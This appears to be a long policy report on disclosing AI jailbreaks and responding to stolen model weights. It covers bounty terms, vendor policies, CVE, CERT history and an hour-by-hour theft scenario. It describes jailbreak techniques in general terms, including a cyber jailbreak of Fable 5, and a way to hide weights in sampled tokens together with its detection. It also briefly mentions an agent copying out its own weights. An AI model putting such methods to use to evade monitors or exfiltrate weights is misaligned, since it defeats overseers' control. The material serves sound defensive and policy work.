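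People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In mid-2026 the American government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that got it to help with hacking. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the government's report at Anthropic's request and without payment. Testers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. Both views are understandable, because someone who reads the fixes can work out what the vulnerabilities were.

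After this episode Anthropic drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, since the industry had none. The four criteria are how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker can turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic measures the gain against what attackers can already do with other tools. According to IT Brief New Zealand, getting a model to find a software flaw might count as a major gain before the flaw is public and as no gain once ordinary scanners can detect it. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without anybody fixing it, or more severe when the developer releases a stronger model.

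### What companies accept

Piao and colleagues searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors listed by the market research company Gartner. They found no disclosure channel for 96 of the vendors (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly addressed AI security. Companies that provide models did better than those that build on other people's models. Among the model providers, 48% mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies, and only 8% had no disclosure channel.

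A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, did not mention AI in its policy but had patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let attackers run code. Among the policies that did mention AI flaws, acceptance of a report depended heavily on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it, out of those that mention it |
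|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 of 9 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 of 10 |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 of 11 |
| Hallucination | 1 of 7 |

The numbers are small and date from August 2025, but the pattern makes sense. Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the vendors' own property, but are much less willing to treat what a model writes as a security problem. Eight vendors excluded certain reports for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven did so because they expected the model to behave that way.

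This leaves out many of the harms people complain about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident records come largely from the press, which probably notices offensive chatbots more often than stolen databases. Even so, someone who finds a harmful answer will usually need a different reporting channel from someone who finds a way into an account.

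### Bounties, secrecy and safe harbours in 2026

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both paid for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only from people they had accepted into a private programme.

OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The reward is for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the April version, required one prompt to get answers to all five biosafety questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. This standard is demanding because a technique that worked on each question 60% of the time would, if the results were independent, succeed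 on all five in only 8% of attempts, though an attacker might need just one answer. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion.

Both companies require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lets participants reveal that the programme exists, but its terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, require express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". But when Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it sets the vendor a deadline. Some difference is reasonable, because a jailbreak for biological weapons can do more harm than most software flaws. However, secrecy about a jailbreak that no longer works mainly protects the company's reputation. It is also unclear whether the agreements let a participant warn another developer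 whose model has the same flaw.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Finders may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic created the programme because the government had just suspended Fable, and they would like the same terms for other dangers. Open publication is harder to justify for biology, but letting finders warn other developers would be useful there too.

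Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google directs people to feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they received no acknowledgement and could report only a single bad answer, not describe a method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed what was then xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model gave step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This could be because the safety team was understaffed, or because the company feared lawsuits, since a written record of a known danger can later help somebody prove negligence.

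Researchers also have legal worries. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. The 67% figure overstates the protection for people who test for jailbreaks, because a safe harbour normally covers only in-scope work, and asking a model for forbidden material may break the developer's terms of use. Longpre and Appel propose that developers publish rules for good-faith research and commit not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke them.

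The British government has encouraged developers to offer more of these programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI see bounties as a way to keep safeguards effective after a model's release.

### One technique, four developers and ninety days

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets four developers' models to write working attack software, and decides to publish on 1 April, 90 days later. The reporting channels in this invented case resemble real ones.

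| Developer | Where the researcher reports | What the developer has done by 1 April | Does the technique still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An open programme for cyber jailbreaks | Trained a classifier on the prompt and many rewordings | No success in 100 attempts |
| B | A web form for harmful content | Retrained its newest model | Rarely on that model, often on an older one still on sale |
| C | A feedback button | Nothing visible | As often as before |
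| D, which publishes its weights | An email address | Released a new version | Rarely on the new version, as before on every old copy |

The researcher has to tell more people than these four. Cloud companies host D's model, and other companies have built products on all four models, often without saying so. Some of these companies could add their own filters, but nobody has a full list of them. If the attack software is good enough, the researcher should probably also tell a government testing body such as CAISI or AISI. If the technique also worked for biological questions, the order of reporting would matter, because submitting it to a private bounty first might prevent the researcher from warning anybody else.

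Whether the flaw is "fixed" depends on what the researcher and the developers agreed to measure. If the exact prompt has to stop working on the newest model, A has succeeded and B and D nearly have. If the technique has to stop working wherever people can use the developer's models, only A comes close, and even A has shown only that the success rate is probably below 3%. A better target would set a maximum success rate over many rewordings and cover every model still on sale. After 1,000 attempts without a success, the researcher could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.3%. The target should also limit how many legitimate requests the model starts refusing, since a developer could otherwise meet it by blocking all questions about security.

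A can change a model on its own servers in the second week without waiting for the others, because the change doesn't give attackers a patch to reverse-engineer. In this respect, coordination is easier than it was for Kaminsky's flaw in the Domain Name System, where the vendors released their patches on the same day.

On 1 April the researcher could publish the exact wording, as full disclosure would require. This would probably make C act, but it would also give attackers a method that works on C's model for now and on old copies of D's model for as long as people keep them. Extending the deadline would not solve the problem with D. Publication also does less good than it would for a software flaw. Users of a vulnerable program can protect themselves by switching it off, but here the user is the attacker, and the people whose systems are attacked may never have heard of C.

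The researcher would do better to publish the type of technique, its success rates and each developer's response, but hold back the wording. C would still have to explain to its customers and regulators why it did nothing for three months. Attackers might work out the wording from the description, so the researcher would have to keep the description fairly general.

### Standard reports and one place to send them

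In this example the researcher had to find four channels and describe the same flaw four times. Longpre and Appel's proposal, which summarises a 2025 paper by 34 authors, would reduce that work. In a standard report, finders would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they would also state how often the bad output appears, which would help developers judge whether a later fix had worked.

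The reports would go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward them to everyone who could help with a fix, including data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. After a delay, it would also send them to the public. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. Longpre and Appel also want bounties to cover safety problems as well as security ones.

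Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, turned part of this proposal into a working tool. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53 fields, while OpenAI's bounty form had seven. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already disclosed the flaw publicly or was about to, although recipients said they needed this to judge urgency. Some limits on what qualified were also hard to follow. Google, for example, defined four categories of prompt attack and accepted three for rewards.

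People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted detail. To act on a report about Claude, for example, Anthropic may need to know the model version, whether the finder used it through the website or another company's product, and in which country. FLARE-AI therefore begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In many places even possessing such material as evidence is a crime, so finders who report it receive guidance on which authorities to contact, and their reports go no further. The other answers determine which questions come next. The form has as many as 30 fields, of which six are compulsory.

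FLARE-AI then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. When the finder names the affected models, FLARE-AI adds the relevant developers, coordinators and incident databases to a list of suggested recipients. The finder can send the report to any of them through FLARE-AI, or download it and send it another way. The researcher in the example could write one report and send it to all four developers and CERT/CC.

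This solves the clerical part of the problem, but it neither obliges C to reply nor finds everyone who has downloaded D's weights. Sending a dangerous prompt to many recipients also creates more places it can leak from. Longpre and colleagues recognise the danger of collecting flaw reports in one place, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

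### How CVE treats model flaws

Software flaws have a shared naming system in CVE, but it covers few model flaws. A CVE vulnerability is a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* applies two tests. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks one of these guarantees, and the flaw must be specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users fix it. On this view, a jailbreak usually fails both tests, because the model is processing text as designed and nearly every model is open to some jailbreak. NVIDIA makes an exception for a model whose training data somebody has deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden trigger, because users can identify the bad file and replace it.

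Flaws in the application around a model fit CVE better. A prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code, received the identifier CVE-2024-3303. The record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the affected versions and the fixed ones, so an administrator knows which version to install. A working group told the CVE Board (2025) that most AI problems arise in applications rather than in models. The group was drafting guidance on when such problems should get an identifier.

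OpenAI can issue CVE identifiers for its own products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally issues none for problems on its own servers, so a jailbreak of ChatGPT is excluded for both reasons. Not issuing identifiers does little harm to users of a hosted model, since they cannot install a fix anyway. It makes less sense for models that people download, because somebody choosing between two versions of D's model would benefit from a public record that one has a serious flaw that the other mostly lacks.

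### A new system or an extension of the old one

Sinha and colleagues oppose separate disclosure centres for AI. They point out that attackers use the easiest way into a system, whether it goes through the model or the ordinary software around it. The attack on ChatGPT Agent went through both, and a finder who had to split the report between two institutions might fail to convince either that the attack was serious. Extending existing institutions should also be cheaper and faster than building new ones.

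Sinha and colleagues also question how new the lack of a fix is. Security practitioners already manage Spectre, a flaw in processor design, and weaknesses in the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is hard to replace. They block known attacks, make new ones harder and add further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues would treat a general technique for jailbreaking as a class of weakness, and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Security databases already make this distinction. The GitLab record, for instance, assigns the flaw to a general category for prompt injection.

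This is persuasive for prompt injections and for agents that can act on other systems, but less so for a model that gives dangerous medical advice or discriminates against job applicants, where the software may be secure. A coordinator that can reproduce a crash in a web browser may also lack the expertise to tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen are correct. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies, too, may assign the two kinds of report to different staff, with engineers repairing software and data scientists retraining models.

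The existing system also has little spare capacity. At a forum on flaws found with AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described sharply rising workloads, duplicate reports and reports of flaws that do not exist. Many thought the current demands were hard to sustain. Thousands of jailbreak reports, many of them variants of each other, would add to the workload.

The two sides disagree less than their positions suggest. Sinha and colleagues are mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, which houses CERT/CC, and two members of CERT there also helped write *FLARE-AI*. That tool gives finders a new place to start a report but sends it on to established bodies, including CERT/CC. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should judge reports that security staff are not trained to assess. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest an independent clearinghouse that would bring in outside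 specialists, grade jailbreaks of every developer's models on one scale and notify all affected companies at once. It could be a new organisation or a specialised part of an existing one, but either would need staff whom developers trust with dangerous prompts.

### Flaws that could help cause mass harm

Publishing a flaw after a deadline is hardest to defend when the details could help someone kill many people. Suppose a developer ignores a report of a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon. If the finder publishes the prompt on day 90, the developer will probably block it within days. In the meantime anyone can use it, and the instructions they save will remain useful after the fix. Knowing the prompt does not help the public protect themselves. If it also works on a model that people have downloaded, it may never be safe to publish.

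Permanent silence also has drawbacks. A developer under no time pressure can leave the flaw in place, and competitors may release models that share it, as happened with the extraction of training data. Governments and customers cannot compare how well companies protect their models. Some capable people will refuse to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one potential participant in OpenAI's biology bounty who thought signing an agreement to stay silent was "a lot to ask", and they observe that many jailbreakers post their findings on X. A finder with no legitimate way to report a jailbreak or be paid for it might also sell it, a risk Anthropic has acknowledged.

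Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret but letting finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers from the start. This resembles what Scott Culp of Microsoft wanted for software in 2001. The idea suits hosted models better than it suited software, because attackers get no patch from which to reconstruct the details, and no administrator needs the details to test a machine. Announcing that a jailbreak exists also reveals little, since AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

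But a threat to publish a summary is weaker than a threat to publish the prompt. The evidence that publicity speeds up repairs comes from software, where vendors knew the details would follow. A developer may decide it can tolerate a critical blog post. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would add some pressure by publishing the number and severity of the jailbreaks found in each model and how long the fixes took.

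Government testers can also press for repairs without publishing anything. AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with access that outsiders do not get, including versions of the models without the usual refusals. Burges Salmon reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifier training in response. But OpenAI had agreed to the tests. If a company ignores safety reports, an outsider who finds a biological jailbreak in its model would need a government body that accepts reports from the public and can require the company to respond.

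## Incident response centres and the response to stolen weights

Incident response centres, often called CERTs or CSIRTs, are the oldest bodies that take reports of security problems from anybody. They began as emergency teams for attacks in progress, so they are an obvious place to seek help when somebody steals a model's weights, though most cannot require a company to do anything.

### Two worms

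On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that he meant as a harmless experiment. It spread to thousands of computers running certain versions of Unix and overloaded them so badly that the internet practically stopped. Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, a history of incident response, describe how computer scientists at American universities and research centres spent two days phoning and emailing each other to stop it. They could not always tell whether a caller was really from MIT, or whether a supposed patch was another virus. They managed largely because many of them already knew each other.

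DARPA, which sponsored the internet, wanted something more dependable than a circle of acquaintances. It had the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set up CERT/CC on a handshake agreement. The centre's main task was to be "a reliable, trusted, 24 hour, single point of contact for computer emergencies". The Defense Department announced it on 6 December, 34 days after the worm appeared, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its head, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work there part-time. Some of the first staff had no background in computer security. They answered the phone, wrote down the problem and passed it to somebody who understood it.

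Other American agencies soon had their own teams. The Energy Department opened one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on 1 February 1989. According to the laboratory's account of the episode, Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He received a fine, probation and community service.

Having several response teams made coordination a problem. In October 1989 the WANK worm (Worms Against Nuclear Killers) infected machines around the world on DECnet networks. Analysts at separate sites studied it independently, and small errors in their work kept them from seeing that they all had the same worm. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, traces its founding in 1990 to the poor coordination that this worm exposed. It began as the "CERT System", with eleven teams, nine of them from the US government. The members changed the name in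 1992 because the old one suggested that everything was centred on Pittsburgh. FIRST later had 313 member teams in 68 countries, according to Communications of the ACM.

AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of 1989. If an intruder got into two companies through the same supplier, each might blame a configuration error of its own and not warn the other.

### From a report to a public warning

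CERT/CC also handles vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet. Its manual, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017), describes the process. In September 2023, for example, the security company Trail of Bits told CERT/CC about LeftoverLocals, a flaw in several makers' graphics chips that was given its name later. The flaw let a program read data that another program had left in the chip's memory, including enough to reconstruct a language model's answers.

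1. Intake. The finder fills in a form, which in CERT/CC's case has 13 compulsory fields, covers any maker's product and allows anonymous reports. Since 2020 the finder, the makers and CERT/CC's staff have been able to discuss a case together on VINCE, a platform that CERT/CC developed.
2. Verification. The staff check whether the report is plausible and complete, and whether somebody has already reported the flaw. They reproduce some flaws themselves, but the maker usually has better equipment for it.
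3. Finding those affected. This is where a centre is most useful to a finder who knows of one vulnerable product and has no idea who else uses the same component. For LeftoverLocals, the list came to seven chip designers. AMD, Apple, Imagination and Qualcomm turned out to have vulnerable products.
4. Private coordination. The makers prepare fixes under an embargo and settle on a date. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, but this case took about four months.
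5. Public advisory. In January 2024 CERT/CC published a note that listed the makers and whether their products were vulnerable. In such notes, "unknown" often means that a maker did not answer, which is about as much pressure as a centre can apply.

### Why people trusted the centres, and what they complained about

CERT/CC sold no competing product, so a vendor could hear about a flaw from it without suspecting that a competitor was behind the warning. It kept reports confidential. It also had no power to punish, so a company could admit a mistake and ask for help without starting an investigation into itself.

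Much of the trust between incident response teams depended on personal relationships. Ken van Wyk, an early member of CERT/CC, organised closed technical meetings for FIRST members and recalled that trust grew slowly over dinner at a local restaurant afterwards. A German team got into FIRST after Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC vouched for it. European teams cut their training course to two days, Thursday and Friday, then added a social event on Friday night because participants wanted time to get to know each other.

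This became harder as the field grew. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 23 of them commercial. Some leading members responded by setting out what a response team should publish about itself, such as whom it serves and how to contact it securely. But nobody could tell from the rules whether a new team would follow them, and checking was slow. Trusted Introducer, a European service that vetted teams for a fee, had listed 55 teams by the end of 2001, 15 months after its launch, but had accredited only eight.

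The centres also had critics. European teams found CERT/CC inadequate as their coordinator, partly because of the time difference with Pittsburgh. When the Melissa virus spread in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and produce a global summary. Vendors who ignored CERT/CC risked only publicity. For most of the 1990s, CERT/CC generally waited for a patch before publishing anything, and its advisories gave little detail about how a flaw worked. Impatience with this helped make Bugtraq popular.

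That last weakness is hard to separate from the centre's strengths, since companies would probably tell less to a body that could fine them. An AI developer whose weights, its most valuable file, had just been stolen would be especially reluctant to share information.

Distrust between nations also limits what response centres can do. In 1999 Moira West-Brown and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, two leading figures in the field, thought it unlikely that any single organisation could gain every nation's trust. Nations at least share an interest in stopping a worm, which threatens everybody on the network, but the most likely thief of frontier weights is a state. That state may have a national response team in the same forum as the victim's, so a developer would want to report to a team in its own country or an allied one.

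### The AI security response team

The Software Engineering Institute added an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. The founding announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, describes the team's tasks as analysing and responding to threats and incidents that arise from advances in AI, and leading research on how to do so. Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* reports that the team has sponsors in the Defense and Homeland Security Departments. It focuses mainly on AI that defence and national security organisations use.

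AISIRT started work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports on a talk that Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, who ran it, gave the following spring. They had modelled it on an ordinary response team and added machine learning specialists. After six months, their first lesson was that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and that existing procedures mostly suit them. But they found that the complexity of AI systems made faults harder to diagnose and that the tools for finding flaws were not yet good enough. McIlvenny expected at least a fifth of the team's structure to change.

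By 2026 AISIRT had a clearer place in the disclosure system. Reports sent to CERT/CC through the reporting tool FLARE-AI arrive in VINCE, where AISIRT and CERT/CC review them together. If a report warrants it, they contact the developers, vendors and integrators concerned. They can also assign CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes. According to McIlvenny in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, this fills a gap because someone who finds a problem in one system usually does not check whether other vendors' products share it.

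Carnegie Mellon's account gives no number of cases, so it is hard to judge how many AISIRT could handle. It may also be receiving fewer reports than it should. McIlvenny thinks many AI flaws have gone unreported, and Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers knew even less about coordinators such as CERT/CC than software security experts did. AISIRT has no more authority over a developer than CERT/CC has over a software maker. Its published procedures cover flaws, which someone can at least try to fix. A theft of weights might fall within its broad mandate, but the team has not described how it would handle one.

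On 17 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) stopped using Carnegie Mellon's VINCE for new vulnerability reports and moved to VINCE-NT, a platform it manages itself. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) lists better support for cases with many parties among the improvements. The change could confuse finders, who now have two similarly named systems to choose from.

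The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which coordinates searches for software vulnerabilities and validates the findings. When Gold Eagle launched in July, The Record reported that the Software Engineering Institute was supporting it and that its administrators were still working out how to distribute the findings without leaks. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found experts who considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. It deals with software flaws, including those that AI finds, and has no evident role when weights are stolen.

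### A weight theft, hour by hour

Written guidance for AI incidents is recent. In *AI Security Priorities*, a field-wide survey by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), experts ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) includes some playbooks. In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices run from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, but they define an incident as something significant that an agent does without instruction from its operator or from an adversary. That definition covers a model that copies out its own weights unprompted, but not a spy who copies them or tricks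 the model into doing so.

Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in a commercial server management product to reach a machine that holds a two-terabyte model. At 21:00 on a Saturday, the intruder starts copying the model at 100 megabytes a second. An alarm goes off five hours later.

| When | What the developer does | What a response centre can add |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 02:00 | Notices that more data is leaving than customers' requests explain | Nothing at that moment, though an earlier warning about the intruder's methods might have brought the alarm forward |
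| The next hour | Blocks outgoing data and cancels the intruder's credentials | Nothing |
| Sunday and the following weeks | Finds the flaw and reports it to the product's maker | Its full set of tools: verification, a list of other users, an embargo, an advisory |
| The same weeks | Works out what left the building | Some help, from analysts and from evidence that other victims have shared |
| From Sunday evening | Tells the government and other developers | A contact who answers at any hour and can pass on a warning without naming the victim |
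| Months or years | Looks for the stolen copy in use | Nothing |

By 02:00 the intruder has 1.8 terabytes, or 90% of the model. A skilled thief might repair the missing tenth with further training, so the developer cannot treat the incomplete copy as harmless. If the developer had limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the intruder would have 18 gigabytes, which is less than 1% of the model and useless.

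The developer loses another six gigabytes every minute the transfer continues. Somebody on duty therefore needs the authority to disconnect servers, and possibly paying customers, before anyone knows whether this is a theft or a misconfigured backup. No outside body can make that decision fast enough. At this rate, the model could be copied 17 times in the four days FIRST took for Melissa.

Investigators of ordinary espionage often wait before expelling an intruder, because if they act too early they may miss a second way in. In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, watched an intruder for about two months with help from US-CERT, the government's own response centre, and then shut that intruder out. During those two months a second intruder had entered with a contractor's credentials. This one stayed, and over the summer copied the government's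 background investigation files. OPM did not discover the loss until 2015. With weights, the developer can avoid part of the dilemma by blocking large outgoing transfers at once and then studying the intruder's other activity. It should also save the logs and memory contents before anyone wipes a server, since these may be the only record of what the intruder took.

Working out what was stolen takes longer than stopping the theft. If the intruder encrypted the data on its way out, the logs may show how many bytes left but not what they contained. Investigators also have to find out whether this was the first attempt, whether the thief took the code needed to run the model, and whether the weights were encrypted with a key the thief didn't take. Encryption helps less on a machine that is answering customers, because ordinary chips can only compute with decrypted weights. If these questions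 can't be settled, it is prudent to assume that the thief has everything.

The flaw in the management product is an ordinary infrastructure vulnerability, so a response centre can handle it as it would any other. Other AI companies may run the same product, and the thief may already be inside their networks. They need to know how the thief got in and what signs the intrusion leaves, but not the victim's name. A government can do more than a centre at this point, because its intelligence agencies may be able to identify the thief and learn where the stolen copy went.

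### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

The alarm in this example depends on an unusual amount of outgoing data. But servers that answer customers send out a lot of data anyway, and an intruder who controls one could hide the weights in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. When two words would work equally well, an intruder can make the server choose one to represent a 0 and the other to represent a 1, and the answer still reads normally. An accomplice with a customer account collects the answers and reassembles the weights file. A filter can catch long strings of numbers or very improbable text, but a careful intruder avoids producing either.

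The defence works because the draw is not truly random: the server computes it from a starting number, called a seed. A second, isolated server that has the prompt, the seed and the answer can work out which token the model should have picked each time. This typically runs at three to ten times the speed of writing the answer, because the checker can process the whole text in parallel. Two uncompromised servers still occasionally pick different tokens, since small rounding differences between chips can change a close choice. The checker therefore estimates how likely an uncompromised server was to produce each token, and the intruder can hide information only in choices that rounding differences would explain.

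On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, with a false-positive rate below 1%. If a system sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. That delay is near the upper end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber abilities, so a similar model might be free to download by the time the thief had the whole file.

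Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts by speed. The fastest are over before anybody can react. If 10,000 servers each leaked a ten-thousandth of the file at only one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would be gone in 200 seconds, so a bandwidth limit has to apply to the servers' combined traffic as well. A theft that lasts days or weeks gives a response team time to step in. One that takes months or years may deliver a model that has lost most of its commercial value. With a checker in place, an intruder has to copy slowly or risk setting off the alarm.

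The method covers only one route for stealing weights. It does not help if the thief copies them from a backup, or if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. It also works only if the intruder has not taken over the checking server. The tests used models much smaller than frontier models. However, the check also reveals bugs that make a server give wrong answers, so engineers would have an everyday reason to keep it running and would be more likely to notice if somebody switched it off.

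Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns organisations that use AI against relying too heavily on prevention, because an undetected incident can go on for a long time. This applies even more to weights, because the developer can limit the loss only if it detects the copying before it finishes.

### Looking for the stolen copy

After a theft, the developer has the best chance of finding its weights if the thief offers the model to the public. Rinberg and colleagues mention existing statistical tests that compare a service's answers with those of a reference model, without access to the service's internals. A developer could run such a test on a suspicious new chatbot, using its own model as the reference. A close match over thousands of answers would be strong evidence of a copy.

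A thief could weaken the match by training the model further, and a weak match would prove little because a distilled model might also resemble the original. More importantly, an intelligence agency has no reason to offer its copy to customers. It can run the model in a sealed data centre, where nobody outside will see its answers, so the developer might learn of the copy only from a defector or another country's spies.

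An incident response centre cannot help once weights have been stolen, because there is no patch to announce and the thief's machine would not be on any list of affected users.

### Earlier thefts that nobody could undo

OPM faced much the same problem in 2015. The stolen background investigation files covered about 21.5 million people and described their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. The intruders, whom American officials linked to China, also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Unlike passwords, fingerprints and family histories cannot be replaced. The government bought identity protection for the victims, which helps against fraud but does little against a foreign intelligence service. More relevantly, the CIA reportedly withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing to limit what China could learn from the files. China could have identified these officers by looking for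 embassy staff who were missing from the stolen State Department records.

Victims of other thefts had better options. In 2011 intruders stole data from the security company RSA that weakened its SecurID tokens, small devices that generate login codes. RSA offered to replace the tokens, which was expensive but would make the stolen data useless against customers who accepted. The NSA could not take back the hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, but Microsoft had patched the Windows flaws behind the most dangerous of them a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the agency. In May the WannaCry worm still used one of those flaws to cripple unpatched machines, including many in British hospitals.

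A developer cannot replace stolen weights the way RSA replaced its tokens, but it can partly copy the response to the theft of the NSA's tools, because it still has the same model as the thief. It can run that model on widely used software, look for the flaws the thief is likely to find, and report them. The two searches would not give identical results, but they should find many of the same easy flaws. A response centre would be very useful here, because it could verify the reports, find the software's makers and press them to fix the flaws quickly, as it does with other vulnerabilities.

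This would need preparation, since a flood of reports could overwhelm both the centre and the volunteers who maintain much of the software. It also would not address the threat of biological weapons. And the developer would have to tell the centre early which model it had lost and what that model can do, when its lawyers and investors might prefer silence.

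## Sharing threat information between rival companies and reporting thefts

A response centre such as CERT/CC takes reports from anyone about any product. Competing companies in the same industry often also want a private channel to warn each other of attacks. American banks have had one since 1999, and leading AI developers agreed on one in 2025. Governments have begun to require AI companies to report certain incidents, but in California a developer whose weights are stolen can usually still keep the theft secret.

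### The 1998 directive and the banks' centre

In May 1998 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63 to protect systems the whole country relies on, such as electricity, banking and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of these systems, so the government often could not see attacks on them. The directive encouraged the owners to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which would gather reports of attacks, remove sensitive details, and pass the rest on to industry and government. It suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a partial model. Clinton's officials had a single centre in mind, but industries founded their own, and there are now more than two dozen.

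The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in October 1999. Its members, about 5,000 banks, insurers and other financial firms, own it and pay fees according to their size. A bank that receives a malicious email can send the centre the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the attached file, and the internet addresses the file tries to contact. The bank can leave its own name off. Analysts compare the report with others and send an alert, which the other members load into their filters.

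The sender decides how widely the information may be shared, using a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. Information marked red is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients may pass amber information to colleagues and clients who need it, and green information to others in their community. Clear information can go to anyone. The labels have no legal force, but other members will probably share less with a member who ignores them.

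Lawyers worried that competitors who regularly swapped information in these exchanges could look like a cartel, and that a regulator or an angry customer might use a shared report against the company that wrote it. In 2014 the American competition authorities stated that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then gave companies an antitrust exemption and limited what regulators could do with the reports. The law, summarised in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or with the federal government, and shields them from liability for specified kinds of sharing and monitoring. It does not protect a company from lawsuits over the breach itself.

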